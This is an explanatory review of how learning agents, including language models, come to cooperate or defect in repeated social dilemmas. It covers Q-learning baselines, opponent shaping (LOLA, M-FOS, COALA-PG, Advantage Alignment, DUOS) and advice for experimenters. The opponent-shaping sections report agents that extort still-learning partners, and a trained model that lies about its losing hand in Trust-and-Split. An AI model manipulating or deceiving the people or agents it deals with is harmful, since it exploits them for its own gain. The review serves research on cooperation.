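| 18–23 | Cooperate and defect in turn | Q(CC, D) falls from 6 to 4.95, below Q(CC, C) |
| 24 onwards | Cooperate | Q(CC, C) rises towards 8 |

In the first stage, each round of mutual defection gives a reward of zero and multiplies Q(DD, D) by 1 − α(1 − γ) = 0.975. Q(DD, D) eventually drops below Q(DD, C), the estimate for the untried action, and both players cooperate. In the second stage, they still defect after mutual cooperation because Q(CC, D) started higher than Q(CC, C). Q(CC, D) then falls too, because defecting together gives a reward of zero. Bertrand and colleagues call the policy in this stage lose-shift. If Q(CC, C) had started below 3.43, the players would have kept this policy and cooperated in half of all rounds indefinitely.

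Adding a constant to every payoff changes all these limits. With a constant of 3, as in the earlier table that avoids negative numbers, the limits become 12, 15.43 and 20, and a table of zeros does not meet the first condition.

Bertrand and colleagues suggest getting starting values by training against random play. In the running example, this gives defecting a value of 6 and cooperating a value of 5 after every outcome. These values are optimistic because a random partner cooperates half the time. They do not meet the conditions above, which are sufficient but not necessary. With the same learning rate and no exploration, the players defect for 8 rounds, alternate for 14, and cooperate from then on.

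### What exploration and shared tables do to the result

With exploration, the proof gives a weaker guarantee. If the learning rate and the exploration rate are small enough, the players reach either win-stay, lose-shift or lose-shift with high probability, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. Exploration here means taking the action with the lower estimate with probability ε. From the equations in the paper, win-stay, lose-shift remains consistent in the donation game only if

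γ(1 − 2ε)(b − c − 2bε) > c.

In the running example, this equilibrium requires an exploration rate ε below about 0.22 at a cost of 0.5 and below about 0.07 at a cost of 1. An exploration rate of 10% would rule it out at a cost of 1 but not at 0.5, and the experimenter might attribute the whole difference to the cost.

Bertrand and colleagues simulated easier games than the running example. Their standard payoffs are 3.8, 3.6, 2 and 1.8, which form a donation game with b = 1.8 and c = 0.2, with a constant added to every payoff. The cost is 0.11 times the benefit, equivalent to a cost of 0.33 at b = 3. They ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds for each combination of learning and exploration rates. Cooperation was most common when both rates were low, and no run cooperated at ε = 0.2. They also trained a small neural network, which reached win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 training steps,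 but they show only five runs.

The biggest limitation is that both players share one table. Without exploration, they always make the same move, so each round ends in mutual cooperation or mutual defection. The table entries for one-sided defection never change, so the rule to defect after it comes from the starting values, not experience.

Because the players always move together, T and S, the payoffs for defecting alone and cooperating alone, have no effect on the learning path. Bertrand and colleagues assume that γ is high enough for win-stay, lose-shift to be an equilibrium, but without exploration the path to steady cooperation doesn't depend on this assumption. At c = 2.5, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.5 points more than mutual defection, and suitably lower starting values lead the players to cooperate in every round, even though no cooperative equilibrium exists at this value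 of c. A player with its own table would gain 2.5 points by defecting once and lose only 0.5 in the following round, but players who always move together never learn this because neither ever defects alone.

### Learners with separate tables

In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) gave each learner its own table and random starting values. Both learners had the same learning rate, discount factor and exploration rate. They used Expected SARSA, which is similar to Q-learning but values the next situation by averaging its estimates, weighted by how often the learner takes each action, instead of taking the highest one.

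Updating each estimate with its exact expected value removed the noise from learning. Under these conditions, with a learning rate of 1, at most 1.6% of starting strategy pairs led to win-stay, lose-shift, whatever the payoffs and other settings. With learning and exploration rates below 0.1, between 40% and 50% of random starting values led to it. Chance variation returned when the learners estimated values from actual rounds of play. The share of pairs playing win-stay, lose-shift then rose above 80% in the main simulations and came close to 100% for many other settings.

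The noise seems to help because learners leave some strategies more easily than others. In the simulations, always defect and grim trigger first became more common and then less so, while win-stay, lose-shift kept spreading. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that win-stay, lose-shift is the most stable of the three under noisy learning, but they have no proof. Too much exploration still prevented cooperation, and too little delayed it.

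Learners that updated after every round took around a million rounds to reach high levels of cooperation, while those that collected a few thousand rounds before each update took about 100,000. An experimenter who stopped much earlier would have recorded a lower cooperation rate from the same learners. Barfuss and Meylahn think this may have happened to Sandholm and Crites, whose trials were probably too short and included too little exploration.

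These results also come from games that favour cooperation. The discount factor in the main simulations was 0.98 or 0.99, so future rounds counted for much more than at 0.75. One of the two games was a donation game with a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.2, equivalent to c = 0.6 at b = 3. In both games mutual cooperation paid 1 and mutual defection 0. In the other game, cooperating alone lost slightly less (0.2 instead of 0.25), but defecting against a cooperator gained more (0.5 instead of 0.25). The study shows that separate selfish learners can reach stable cooperation, but it doesn't give a baseline for the higher costs in the running example.

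### Learning by selection

Selection can also improve strategies. In the process that Nowak studied in 2026, nobody updates a table during play. Each member of a population has a fixed strategy, plays a few repeated games and adds up its payoffs. It then adopts a random new strategy with probability μ, the mutation rate. Otherwise it picks another member at random and may copy that member's strategy, with a probability that rises with the difference between their payoffs:

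1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is the other member's payoff minus its own, scaled by the number of games.

The intensity of selection β sets how strongly copying depends on payoffs. At β = 0, members copy better and worse strategies equally often.

In large populations, this process reached the highest possible average payoff in every prisoner's dilemma that Nowak tested, except donation games in which the cost was extremely close to the benefit. In a donation game, the average payoff as a share of the maximum equals the cooperation rate. When the cost was 95% of the benefit, memory-two strategies, which depend on the last two rounds, had a median cooperation rate of 54% in populations of 100, 97% in populations of 1,000 and 99% in populations of 10,000. With memory-one strategies and a cost of 99% of the benefit, cooperation failed completely in populations below about 2,500 and reached 91% in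 populations of 100,000. When the cost was 99.8% of the benefit, cooperation collapsed at every population size tested.

The marginal value formula helps explain why selection can succeed where gradient learners fail. A gradient learner has to build up p − q in small steps, and cooperating loses points until the gap is large enough. Mutation can produce a fully reciprocal strategy in one step, and a few such strategies can spread by cooperating with one another. Nowak's mutation method produces them often, because each of the four probabilities has a one-third chance of being almost 0 and a one-third chance of being almost 1. About one mutant in 81 is therefore nearly tit-for-tat, and with 1,000 members and a mutation rate of 1%, one appears about every eight generations. When Nowak drew the probabilities uniformly instead, many games stayed at low payoffs.

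Sustained cooperation requires a mutation rate that is neither too low nor too high. When the cost of cooperating was 95% of the benefit, populations of 1,000 with fairly strong selection cooperated more than 90% of the time at mutation rates between 0.03% and 4%. At lower rates, a suitable mutant can take tens of thousands of generations to appear in a defecting population. At higher rates, mutation replaces good strategies faster than selection can spread them. Mutation also helps preserve cooperation in large populations. Cooperation usually breaks down when reciprocators gradually become too lenient and defectors exploit them, and the variety that mutation adds slows this drift. In populations of 100, however, more mutation only shortened the periods of cooperation.

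Selection that is too strong also prevents cooperation, because populations get stuck in defection. The simulated games had no end, except in a check where each game continued with probability 0.999. With games this long, cooperation can be an equilibrium at almost any cost below the benefit. Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium at δ = 0.75 and c = 2.5, and these simulations don't show what selection would do in that case.

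### Running a selfish baseline

The selfish baseline depends heavily on the learner. The next table gives long-run cooperation rates at b = 3 for three of the learners above, calculated from their update rules:

| Selfish learners | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 1.5 | c = 2 | c = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient learners starting from coin tosses, in a very long game | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
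| Q-learners without memory, with rare Boltzmann exploration | Near 100% | Undecided | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Q-learners with one shared table, no exploration and suitable starting values | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

None of these learners gives any weight to its partner's points. If an agent cooperates 80% of the time at c = 1, an experimenter therefore needs to know how often a selfish version of the same agent would cooperate before attributing the result to something like concern for the partner or a special training method.

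The selfish version should have the same memory, kind of policy and amount of training as the agent under study, and it should play the same game at every cost of cooperating. Its reward should be only its own points. If the agent under study trains with a separate partner, each selfish learner also needs its own table or network, because learners that share one can learn to cooperate where separate learners would stop. For a language model, the closest match is a copy of the same model trained further on its own points alone.

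Two runs with the same settings can end in different equilibria, so an experiment needs many runs. With 100 random seeds, if about half the runs end in cooperation, the estimated share has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. The experimenter should report the share of runs that end in each strategy as well as the average cooperation rate. An average of 50% could mean that half the pairs always cooperate and half always defect, or that every pair is stuck in lose-shift. The experimenter can distinguish these cases by running separate test games with exploration switched off, starting from each possible outcome of the previous round.

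The experimenter should also vary the learning rate, exploration rate, starting values and length of training, choosing the ranges before seeing the results. Tuning the agent under study carefully while leaving the selfish learner at default settings would make the agent look more cooperative than it is. Runs should continue until the cooperation rate stops changing, which may happen long after the learners start defecting.

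The agent's cost curve can then go on the same graph as the full range of results from selfish learners. Suppose that selfish learners cooperate in up to 85% of decisions at c = 1 under some reasonable settings, but in no more than 5% at c = 1.5 under any of them. If the agent cooperates in 90% of decisions at c = 1 and 70% at c = 1.5, selfish learning could explain most of its cooperation at c = 1 but very little of it at c = 1.5.

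## What changes when agents take each other's learning into account

An independent learner updates its policy as if its partner's policy were fixed. If the partner is also learning, the learner's own behaviour affects what the partner learns. For example, a partner that loses points whenever it defects will learn to defect less. The training of a learning-aware agent takes this effect into account. Researchers call this approach opponent shaping, and *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines shaping as acting to manipulate how another player learns.

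Learning-aware agents can cooperate with each other in games where independent learners defect, even if each agent is rewarded only for its own points. They can also exploit independent learners, sometimes leaving them with less than they would earn from mutual defection.

### LOLA and the partner's next step

The method that started this research dates from 2017. Its name, LOLA, comes from the title of the paper, *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Let V₁ and V₂ be the two players' expected returns, and θ₁ and θ₂ the parameters of their policies. An independent learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂ is the step its partner would take next if it were an independent learner with step size η. If this step is small, the update is approximately

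θ₁ ← θ₁ + α∇₁V₁ + αη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here, α is the agent's own step size, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are the gradients with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. An independent learner uses only the α∇₁V₁ term in its update. The extra term multiplies how much the agent would gain from a change in its partner's policy (∇₂V₁) by how much the agent can influence that change (∇₁∇₂V₂).

A simplified case shows why this favours reciprocity. Suppose the partner is an independent learner without memory, which cooperates with the same probability y in every round. The agent cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperates and q after its partner defects. In the running example at c = 1, a game lasts four rounds on average, so three rounds follow the first. If the partner raises y, it loses 1 point more often in all four rounds, but the agent's chance of giving it 3 points rises in the last three, in proportion to p −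 q. The slope of the partner's return with respect to y is therefore 9(p − q) − 4, and the partner learns to cooperate more if p − q is above 0.44, the same threshold as in the last section.

Now let p, q and y all start at 0.5. An independent learner in the agent's place would lower both p and q, because cooperating costs a point and this partner does not respond within the game. The extra term in LOLA pulls p and q apart. Raising y is worth 12 points to the agent (3 points in each of four rounds), and raising p or lowering q increases the partner's slope by 9. The extra term is therefore 12 × 9 × η = 108η for p, and −108η for q. With η = 0.05, the gradients are:

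| Agent's probability of cooperating | Independent learner's gradient | Extra LOLA term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the partner cooperates (p) | −1.5 | +5.4 | +3.9 |
| After the partner defects (q) | −1.5 | −5.4 | −6.9 |

The agent moves towards tit-for-tat because reciprocity makes cooperating worthwhile for its partner. Once p − q exceeds 0.44, the partner's learning raises y. At c = 2.5, p − q would have to exceed 1, so no choice of p and q could make this partner learn to cooperate.

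Adding 2 points to each payoff in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* gives a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. On this scale, LOLA agents paired with each other averaged 0.94 points per round over 50 runs, close to the 1 point each would get from steady mutual cooperation. Independent learners paired with each other averaged 0.02. The paper reports an 81% probability of tit-for-tat for LOLA agents and 21% for independent learners. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from play, the probability for LOLA agents fell to 66%. In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were of their own colour, while independent learners ignored colour.

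To calculate the extra term, a LOLA agent needs its partner's parameters and payoffs. It can instead model its partner's policy from the partner's moves, but in the Coin Game this lowered the share of matching coins to about 60%.

LOLA also assumes that its partner is an independent learner, which is wrong when two LOLA agents play each other. *COLA* (2022) describes their behaviour as "arrogant", because each assumes that it can shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped itself. This can lead to crashes in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) reports that two LOLA agents averaged −86 points in a version where each driver loses 100 points in a crash.

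### Shaping a partner over many games

LOLA accounts for only the partner's next learning step. Lu and colleagues developed M-FOS, a method that accounts for many more steps and needs no formula for how the partner learns. M-FOS treats a long series of games as one larger game. After each game, the partner updates its policy as usual, and M-FOS chooses its own policy for the next game. M-FOS is trained to maximize its total reward over the series, which covered 100 updates in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It can therefore learn by ordinary trial and error how its early choices affect the partner's later play.

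Lu and colleagues used the same payoffs as the LOLA experiments. In a donation game, we can use the two players' payoffs to calculate how often each cooperated. With b = 2 and c = 1, players who cooperate at rates x and y earn 2y − x and 2x − y per round. Solving these equations gives the rates in the last column.

| Pairing | Average payoffs (2 points added) | Implied cooperation rates |
|---|---|---|
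| Two independent learners | 0.02 each | 2% each |
| LOLA and an independent learner | 0.70 and 0.48 | 55% and 63% |
| Two LOLA agents | 0.91 each | 91% each |
| M-FOS and an independent learner | 1.49 and −0.14 | 40% and 95% |
| M-FOS and LOLA | 1.27 and −0.09 | 36% and 82% |
| Two M-FOS agents | 0.99 each | 99% each |

The independent learner cooperated in about 95% of rounds with M-FOS and earned less than it would have from mutual defection. A fixed extortionate strategy could not do this to a partner that had learned its best reply, because the partner could always defect and earn at least zero. M-FOS did it by changing its policy faster than the learner could adjust. It played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then switched back and forth between an extortionate policy and defection.

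The result against LOLA is less certain. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimization methods and reported the better result for each pairing. M-FOS exploited LOLA when they used a genetic algorithm, but with the other method both agents earned about 0.97 points each.

To train the M-FOS pairs, Lu and colleagues started with independent learners as opponents and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents. The resulting agents played something close to tit-for-tat. M-FOS's training partners thus largely determine whether it learns to exploit or to reciprocate. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) also draws this contrast.

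### Why agents that extort can learn to cooperate

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains how selfish learning-aware agents come to cooperate. It uses exact gradients to study memory-one policies in a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1.

Their explanation starts with a learning-aware agent that trains against independent learners. The agent learns to extort them, making cooperation their best reply while keeping the larger share of the gains. It learns this even if it always defects at first, because over a series of games it can find out that rewarding cooperation makes the learners cooperate more.

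If two agents that have learned extortion then train against each other, each has a reason to cooperate more. The extortionate strategy from the running example, (0; 1, 1/6, 5/6, 0) at c = 1, shows why. Two copies earn nothing, because they never start cooperating. Suppose that both keep their responses to later outcomes but can change their first move. The table gives the player's expected points:

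| | Partner cooperates first | Partner defects first |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates first | 8 | 2.67 |
| Player defects first | 5.33 | 0 |

The player earns more by cooperating first, whatever its partner does. When both learn this, they cooperate in every round and earn 8 points each. Each player seeks the larger share, but the strategy it has learned rewards the other for cooperating.

In a mixed population, games against independent learners move learning-aware agents away from defection and towards extortion, while games against other learning-aware agents move them from extortion towards cooperation. In simulations with 32 random seeds, agents in mixed groups learned to cooperate. Groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection because they could no longer observe anyone learning during a series of games, and so could not discover the value of reciprocity.

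The same reasoning explains why LOLA works. A LOLA agent calculates how an independent learner would respond, but starts that imaginary learner from the other LOLA agent's current policy. If the agent looks only a few steps ahead, the imaginary learner still behaves much like the other LOLA agent, so the calculation includes both pressures. Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA agents earned little together when they looked many steps ahead. One of these agents extorted a new independent learner trained against it, so the low scores came from two agents trying to extort each other, not from a return to always defecting.

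Meulemans and colleagues also developed COALA-PG, a training method that does not need the partner's parameters or learning rule. The agent is a sequence model whose input covers many consecutive games, so it can detect changes in how its partner plays. The partner usually plays a batch of games in parallel before updating, and an action in any one of them can affect how the partner later plays in all of them. COALA-PG therefore credits each action with the later rewards from the whole batch. When the researchers left out this step, or trained the same model with the M-FOS update, the agents defected.

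In the prisoner's dilemma, COALA-PG agents first kept independent learners from defecting and then exploited them towards the end of the series. In a two-player version of Cleanup, they also did less of the cleaning than the independent learners they played with. But the independent learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods, partly because both players spent less time freezing each other with beams. COALA-PG agents divided the cleaning more evenly when they played each other.

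The evidence for cooperation in mixed groups needs more replication. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt COALA-PG from the original paper because its code had not been released. Their version learned to exploit independent learners but did not reproduce the cooperation in mixed groups.

### Cooperation from varied partners

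Weis and colleagues produced a similar result without telling agents anything about learning or separating fast learners from slow ones. They trained sequence models in games of 100 rounds, with b = 2 and c = 1. Each model played half its games against another learning model and half against a memory-one player with five probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The models had to work out from the moves which kind of partner they had.

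Two training methods both led the learning models to cooperate with each other across 10 random seeds. One was a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that treats the other player as part of the environment. In the other, the model learns to predict the actions, observations and rewards in a game, simulates the next 15 rounds to estimate the value of each action, and shifts its choices towards the action with the higher estimated value.

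The models learned to defect against each other in two variations of the experiment. In one, they trained only against other learning models, so they had no need to learn how to adapt to different partners. In the other, the researchers identified the partner at the start of each game, using either a memory-one player's probabilities or a marker for a learning model, so the models could choose a strategy for each kind of partner without watching how it played.

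Rewards from random partners alone do not explain why the models learned to cooperate. In a long game with these payoffs, cooperating with a partner who reacts only to the last move earns more than defecting if p − q is above 0.5, which happens only one time in eight when p and q are random. This is a rough guide, because the random players in Weis and colleagues' experiments also react to their own last move. But Weis and colleagues do report that the models often defected against partners whose play did not resemble tit-for-tat.

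To find out what produced the cooperation, the researchers trained models in stages:

- A model that trained only against random memory-one players learned to identify its partner's strategy during a game and move towards the best reply.
- They then froze this model and trained a new one against it. The new model learned to extort it, because a partner that adapts during a game can be led into cooperating on bad terms.
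- Finally, they trained two extortionate models against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during the game, and the weight updates reinforced this change.

With the standard algorithm, the last stage was unstable, and some runs returned to mutual defection after moving towards cooperation. Even so, the stages support the explanation by Meulemans and colleagues. A model that adapts within a game takes the place of the independent learner. Language models adapt in the same way, so a partner could shape one during a single game.

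### Language models that train against each other

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether independent training also makes language models greedy. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, rewarding each player only for its own points. The three games were:

- The repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the actions labelled A and B.
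- Split No-Comm, in which two players repeatedly propose how to divide hats, books and balls. An item can be worth 1 point to one player and 10 to the other, so both do best over time if each item goes to the player who values it more.
- Trust-and-Split, in which the players divide coins. Each has a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points instead of 1. They exchange messages before making their proposals, and may lie.

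Independent training ended in greedy play in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model at first earned more than two constant defectors would, then drifted towards defection. In Trust-and-Split, the models reported their hands honestly but then asked for all the coins.

LOLA is impractical for language models because its computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche and colleagues instead adapted Advantage Alignment, which works with advantages. The advantage of an action is how much better the player can expect to do by taking it than it would on average in that situation. The update to agent 1's parameters is proportional to the expected value of

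Σₜ γᵗ [A₁(t) + βγA₂(t) Σₖ₍ₖ﹤ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏA₁(k)] ∇log π₁(t)

A₁(t) and A₂(t) are the two players' advantages in round t, and ∇log π₁(t) is the change in parameters that makes agent 1's action in that round more likely. With β = 0, only A₁(t) remains in the brackets, and the agent is an independent learner. If recent rounds went better than expected for agent 1, the inner sum is positive and the added term reinforces actions that help its partner. If they went worse than expected, the term reinforces actions that hurt the partner.

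The running example shows how this produces reciprocity. Suppose both players have been choosing at random at c = 1, so each earns 1 point per round on average. Cooperating has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1.5 for its partner. With β = 1 and γ = 0.75, and counting only the previous round, the bracket for cooperating is:

| Previous round (own move first) | Agent's advantage in that round | Bracket for cooperating now |
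|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | +1 | −0.5 + 0.84 = 0.34 |
| Cooperated, partner defected | −2 | −0.5 − 1.69 = −2.19 |
| Defected, partner cooperated | +2 | −0.5 + 1.69 = 1.19 |
| Both defected | −1 | −0.5 − 0.84 = −1.34 |

The update makes cooperation more likely after the partner cooperated and less likely after it defected, which is tit-for-tat. The result depends on both β and the cost of cooperating. At c = 1.5, the value after mutual cooperation is −0.12 with β = 1 but 0.52 with β = 2. An agent's switch point may therefore partly reflect the β its developers chose.

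Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with this method, using eight random seeds in each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with one another and with a program that always cooperated. Against a program that always defected, they lost the first round and then defected. The next table gives average payoffs per round in the other two games. In Split No-Comm, the greedy and cooperative players were fixed programs. In Trust-and-Split, they were trained models, the greedy ones on their own reward and the cooperative ones on the sum of both players' rewards.

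| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy players | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |

Advantage Alignment agents earned more together than greedy players did, and greedy players gained little from them, but they also took more than an equal share from cooperative partners. Two of the eight seeds still ended in greedy play. Training another model, Olmo 3, failed in all three runs, although the researchers had not tuned the settings for it.

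Removing the added term (β = 0) brought back greedy play, and average payoffs fell from 2.96 to 1.0 in the prisoner's dilemma, from 111 to 83 in Split No-Comm and from 41 to 29 in Trust-and-Split. In Split No-Comm, payoffs also fell to the greedy level when the agents played only against their latest versions instead of sometimes playing older ones.

To test exploitability, Piche and colleagues trained a small independent learner against a fixed partner in Trust-and-Split. When the partner was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, the learner's reward rose while its partner's fell. The learner sometimes claimed that its losing hand had won, and the larger model accepted this. When the partner was an Advantage Alignment agent, the learner ended up cooperating because it could not earn more by being greedy.

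A language model can also learn to exploit a partner that is still learning. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B. One copy updated after every game of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after every five games, and its prompt included a running count of how often each outcome had occurred in those games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned 3.96 points per round and its partner 0.10, whereas two independent learners earned 1 each.

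Garcia Segura and colleagues also got a shaper to bring about mutual cooperation, but only by changing its reward so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest payoff. The partner still trained on the original payoffs and earned 2.86 points per round. The shaper cooperated because of its altered reward, so the experiment does not show that selfish shapers cooperate.

### A learned rule for learning

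Researchers designed the update formulas for LOLA and Advantage Alignment by hand. Lee and colleagues introduced DUOS, a method that learns its own update rule in the form of a neural network. After each match of 20 rounds, the network receives a summary of the agent's experience, including how often each situation occurred, what the partner did next and what the agent earned. It then changes the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation. The network stays fixed after training, while the policy it updates starts from random values with each new partner.

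Lee and colleagues trained the rule by having DUOS agents play series of 100 matches. At first, 40% of the training was against copies, 40% against independent learners and 20% against players that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. They later added opponents trained to exploit the rule. The rule is meant to earn high payoffs throughout a series, but it does not explicitly calculate how the partner will learn.

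The repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament used the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with 50 matches per series. DUOS came first out of nine methods, earning an average of 2.18 points per round against the other eight. LOLA with a fitted model of its partner was second with 1.96. DUOS earned less than its partner in six of its eight pairings. Like tit-for-tat in Axelrod's tournaments, it won on total points rather than by beating each opponent. DUOS also had the highest average score among the four methods that played all five games.

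DUOS behaved very differently against an independent learner than with copies of itself. Against the learner, both players began by cooperating in about half of the rounds. By the end of the series, the learner cooperated 92.9% of the time and DUOS 16.4%. Averaged over the series, DUOS earned 3.96 points per round and the learner 0.90, less than the 1 point each would have earned from mutual defection. When DUOS played a copy of itself, both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over the series and in 99.8% by the end.

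To check whether a single good strategy could explain the independent learner's cooperation, Lee and colleagues replayed each series with DUOS using its final policy from the first match. The learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its high cooperation rate in the original series depended on DUOS changing its policy as the learner changed.

DUOS did not learn to shape its partners in every game. In the Coin Game, its rule ended up almost identical to ordinary independent learning, and DUOS came third out of five. The researchers suggest that the form of the rule was too restrictive, because it could only multiply ordinary updates by a number between −1 and 1.

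### What to check when a learning-aware agent cooperates

Some of these methods use information that a player would not normally have, and some include the partner's results in training. The table lists the information each method gets about the partner beyond the game's moves and outcomes.

| Method | Private information about the partner | Does training include the partner's payoffs? |
|---|---|---|
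| LOLA | Its payoffs, and its parameters or a model fitted to its moves | Only to predict its learning |
| M-FOS | Its policy in matrix games and its rewards in the Coin Game | No |
| COALA-PG | None | No |
| Weis and colleagues' models | None, except in the test that identified partners | No |
| Advantage Alignment | Its advantages, during training only | Yes, through the added term |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper | None | No, but one version had an extra reward for mutual cooperation |
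| DUOS | None once the rule is trained | Yes, when training with copies |

When DUOS trained with a copy, Lee and colleagues credited both agents with the average of their two payoffs. A change to the rule therefore counted as an improvement even if it lowered the agent's own payoff, as long as it raised the copy's payoff by more. This shared reward may account for some of the mutual cooperation between copies. To find out whether selfish training is enough to produce that cooperation, an experimenter should repeat the test and credit each agent only with its own payoff.

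COALA-PG and the models trained by Weis and colleagues provide clearer evidence that agents can learn to cooperate without giving any weight to their partner's points. A high cooperation rate between copies is therefore not evidence of concern for others. Experiments that compare an agent with selfish baselines should include learning-aware agents among those baselines, because using only independent learners can underestimate how much selfish agents cooperate.

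Pairing the agent with an independent learner that keeps updating would show whether the agent also exploits weaker partners. The experimenter should report each player's cooperation rate and payoff, because an average can hide one-sided cooperation. In the DUOS pairing, the average cooperation rate was about 55% by the end, although one player was giving almost all the help. Repeating the series with the agent using its final policy throughout, as Lee and colleagues did, shows how much of the partner's cooperation depends on the agent continuing to adapt.

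These experiments also leave the effect of cost largely unexplored. The prisoner's dilemma experiments with LOLA, M-FOS, COALA-PG and Weis and colleagues' models all used a cost of half the benefit, equivalent to c = 1.5 in the running example. They give one point on a cost curve, and finding a switch point would require training or testing at other costs.

Learning across games can also change what the highest cost in the running example measures. With δ = 0.75, selfish players have no cooperative equilibrium at c = 2.5 if each game stands alone. But if the same two agents play a series of 100 games and their learning carries over, a defection in one game can lower an agent's payoff in many later ones. The series works like a single game of about 400 rounds, and a selfish agent that values its total payoff over the series may have a reason to cooperate at c = 2.5. For c = 2.5 to remain a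 test of unselfish cooperation, the experimenter should stop all learning before the test and clear both agents' memories between games.

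## Choosing partners and recovering the strategy

Suppose an agent cooperates in half of its moves against a partner who cooperates at random half the time. The agent may be choosing at random too, or it may be playing tit-for-tat, copying its partner's last move. After the first round, both strategies have an expected cooperation rate of 50% and, with b = 3 and c = 1, earn an average of 1 point a round, so neither measure can distinguish them. They can be distinguished by pairing the agent with a partner who always defects. A random agent still cooperates half the time and loses 0.5 points a round on average, while a tit-for-tat agent loses 1 point in the first round and then stops cooperating.

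### What each partner can reveal

The next table gives long-run cooperation rates for five strategies, assuming nobody makes a mistake. Forgiver, (1; 1, 0, 1, 1), defects only after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected.

| Strategy | Partner always cooperates | Partner cooperates at random half the time | Partner always defects | Copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
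| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Forgiver | 100% | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| Grim trigger | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The first three partners together separate all five strategies, though no single partner does. The copy adds no information here because its column is the same as the first.

Pairing an agent with copies of itself shows whether many instances of one model could keep cooperating with each other. Pairing it with differently trained agents shows whether its cooperation depends on habits that its usual partners share. Because the result of this second test depends on which agents are included, experimenters should report both players' results for each pairing.

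Fixed strategies give every agent the same test, and the experimenter can calculate the best reply to them. But they never learn, so they can't show whether an agent would shape a partner's learning. A random partner produces all four outcomes of a round, but it gives a selfish agent no reason to cooperate, because the agent's actions don't affect the partner's next move.

The same agent can look very different when it plays with copies of itself than when it plays with fixed partners. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models in a six-player game where each player starts with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool ends below the target of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units. If p is below 0.5, the group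 does best on average by contributing nothing.

When all six players were copies of one model, four of the five models (Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) contributed about 18 to 21 units per player at every positive level of risk. The fifth, Grok 4.20, usually contributed much more. When p was zero and contributing could not help anyone, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing, but the other four models still gave between 18 and 37 units. Their contributions at high risk may therefore not have been sensible cooperation.

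The researchers also placed each model with five scripted players. The models made the best reply in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 it was the equal split they usually chose anyway. When the scripted players never contributed, the group was certain to miss the target. Contributing early could still help a model learn about its partners, but Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 each gave another 11 to 12 units after the group could no longer reach the target.

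The four models other than Grok 4.20 responded to their partners. Partner type explained 69% to 92% of the variation in their contributions, while the level of risk, including its interaction with partner type, explained at most 5%. For a player who always made the best reply, risk would have explained half of the variation.

Groups of six Gemini players always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round, and the Gemini players had not contributed enough in earlier rounds to make up for it.

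The prompt in these experiments did not give the models a goal. When Huynh and colleagues reworded it neutrally and added that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude and Gemini gave almost nothing at zero risk, but Grok still gave 37 units. Some of the waste may therefore come from how the models interpreted their goal.

### Measures of how an agent responds

An experimenter can learn more from the same games by calculating separate cooperation rates for different situations. For a memory-one strategy, most of these rates follow from its five probabilities.

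| Measure | What to calculate | For a memory-one strategy |
|---|---|---|
| First-round cooperation | Share of games in which the agent starts by cooperating | p₀ |
| Reciprocation | Cooperation rate after the partner cooperated, minus the rate after it defected | p_CC − p_CD and p_DC − p_DD |
| Retaliation | How often the agent defects after cooperating with a partner who defected | 1 − p_CD |
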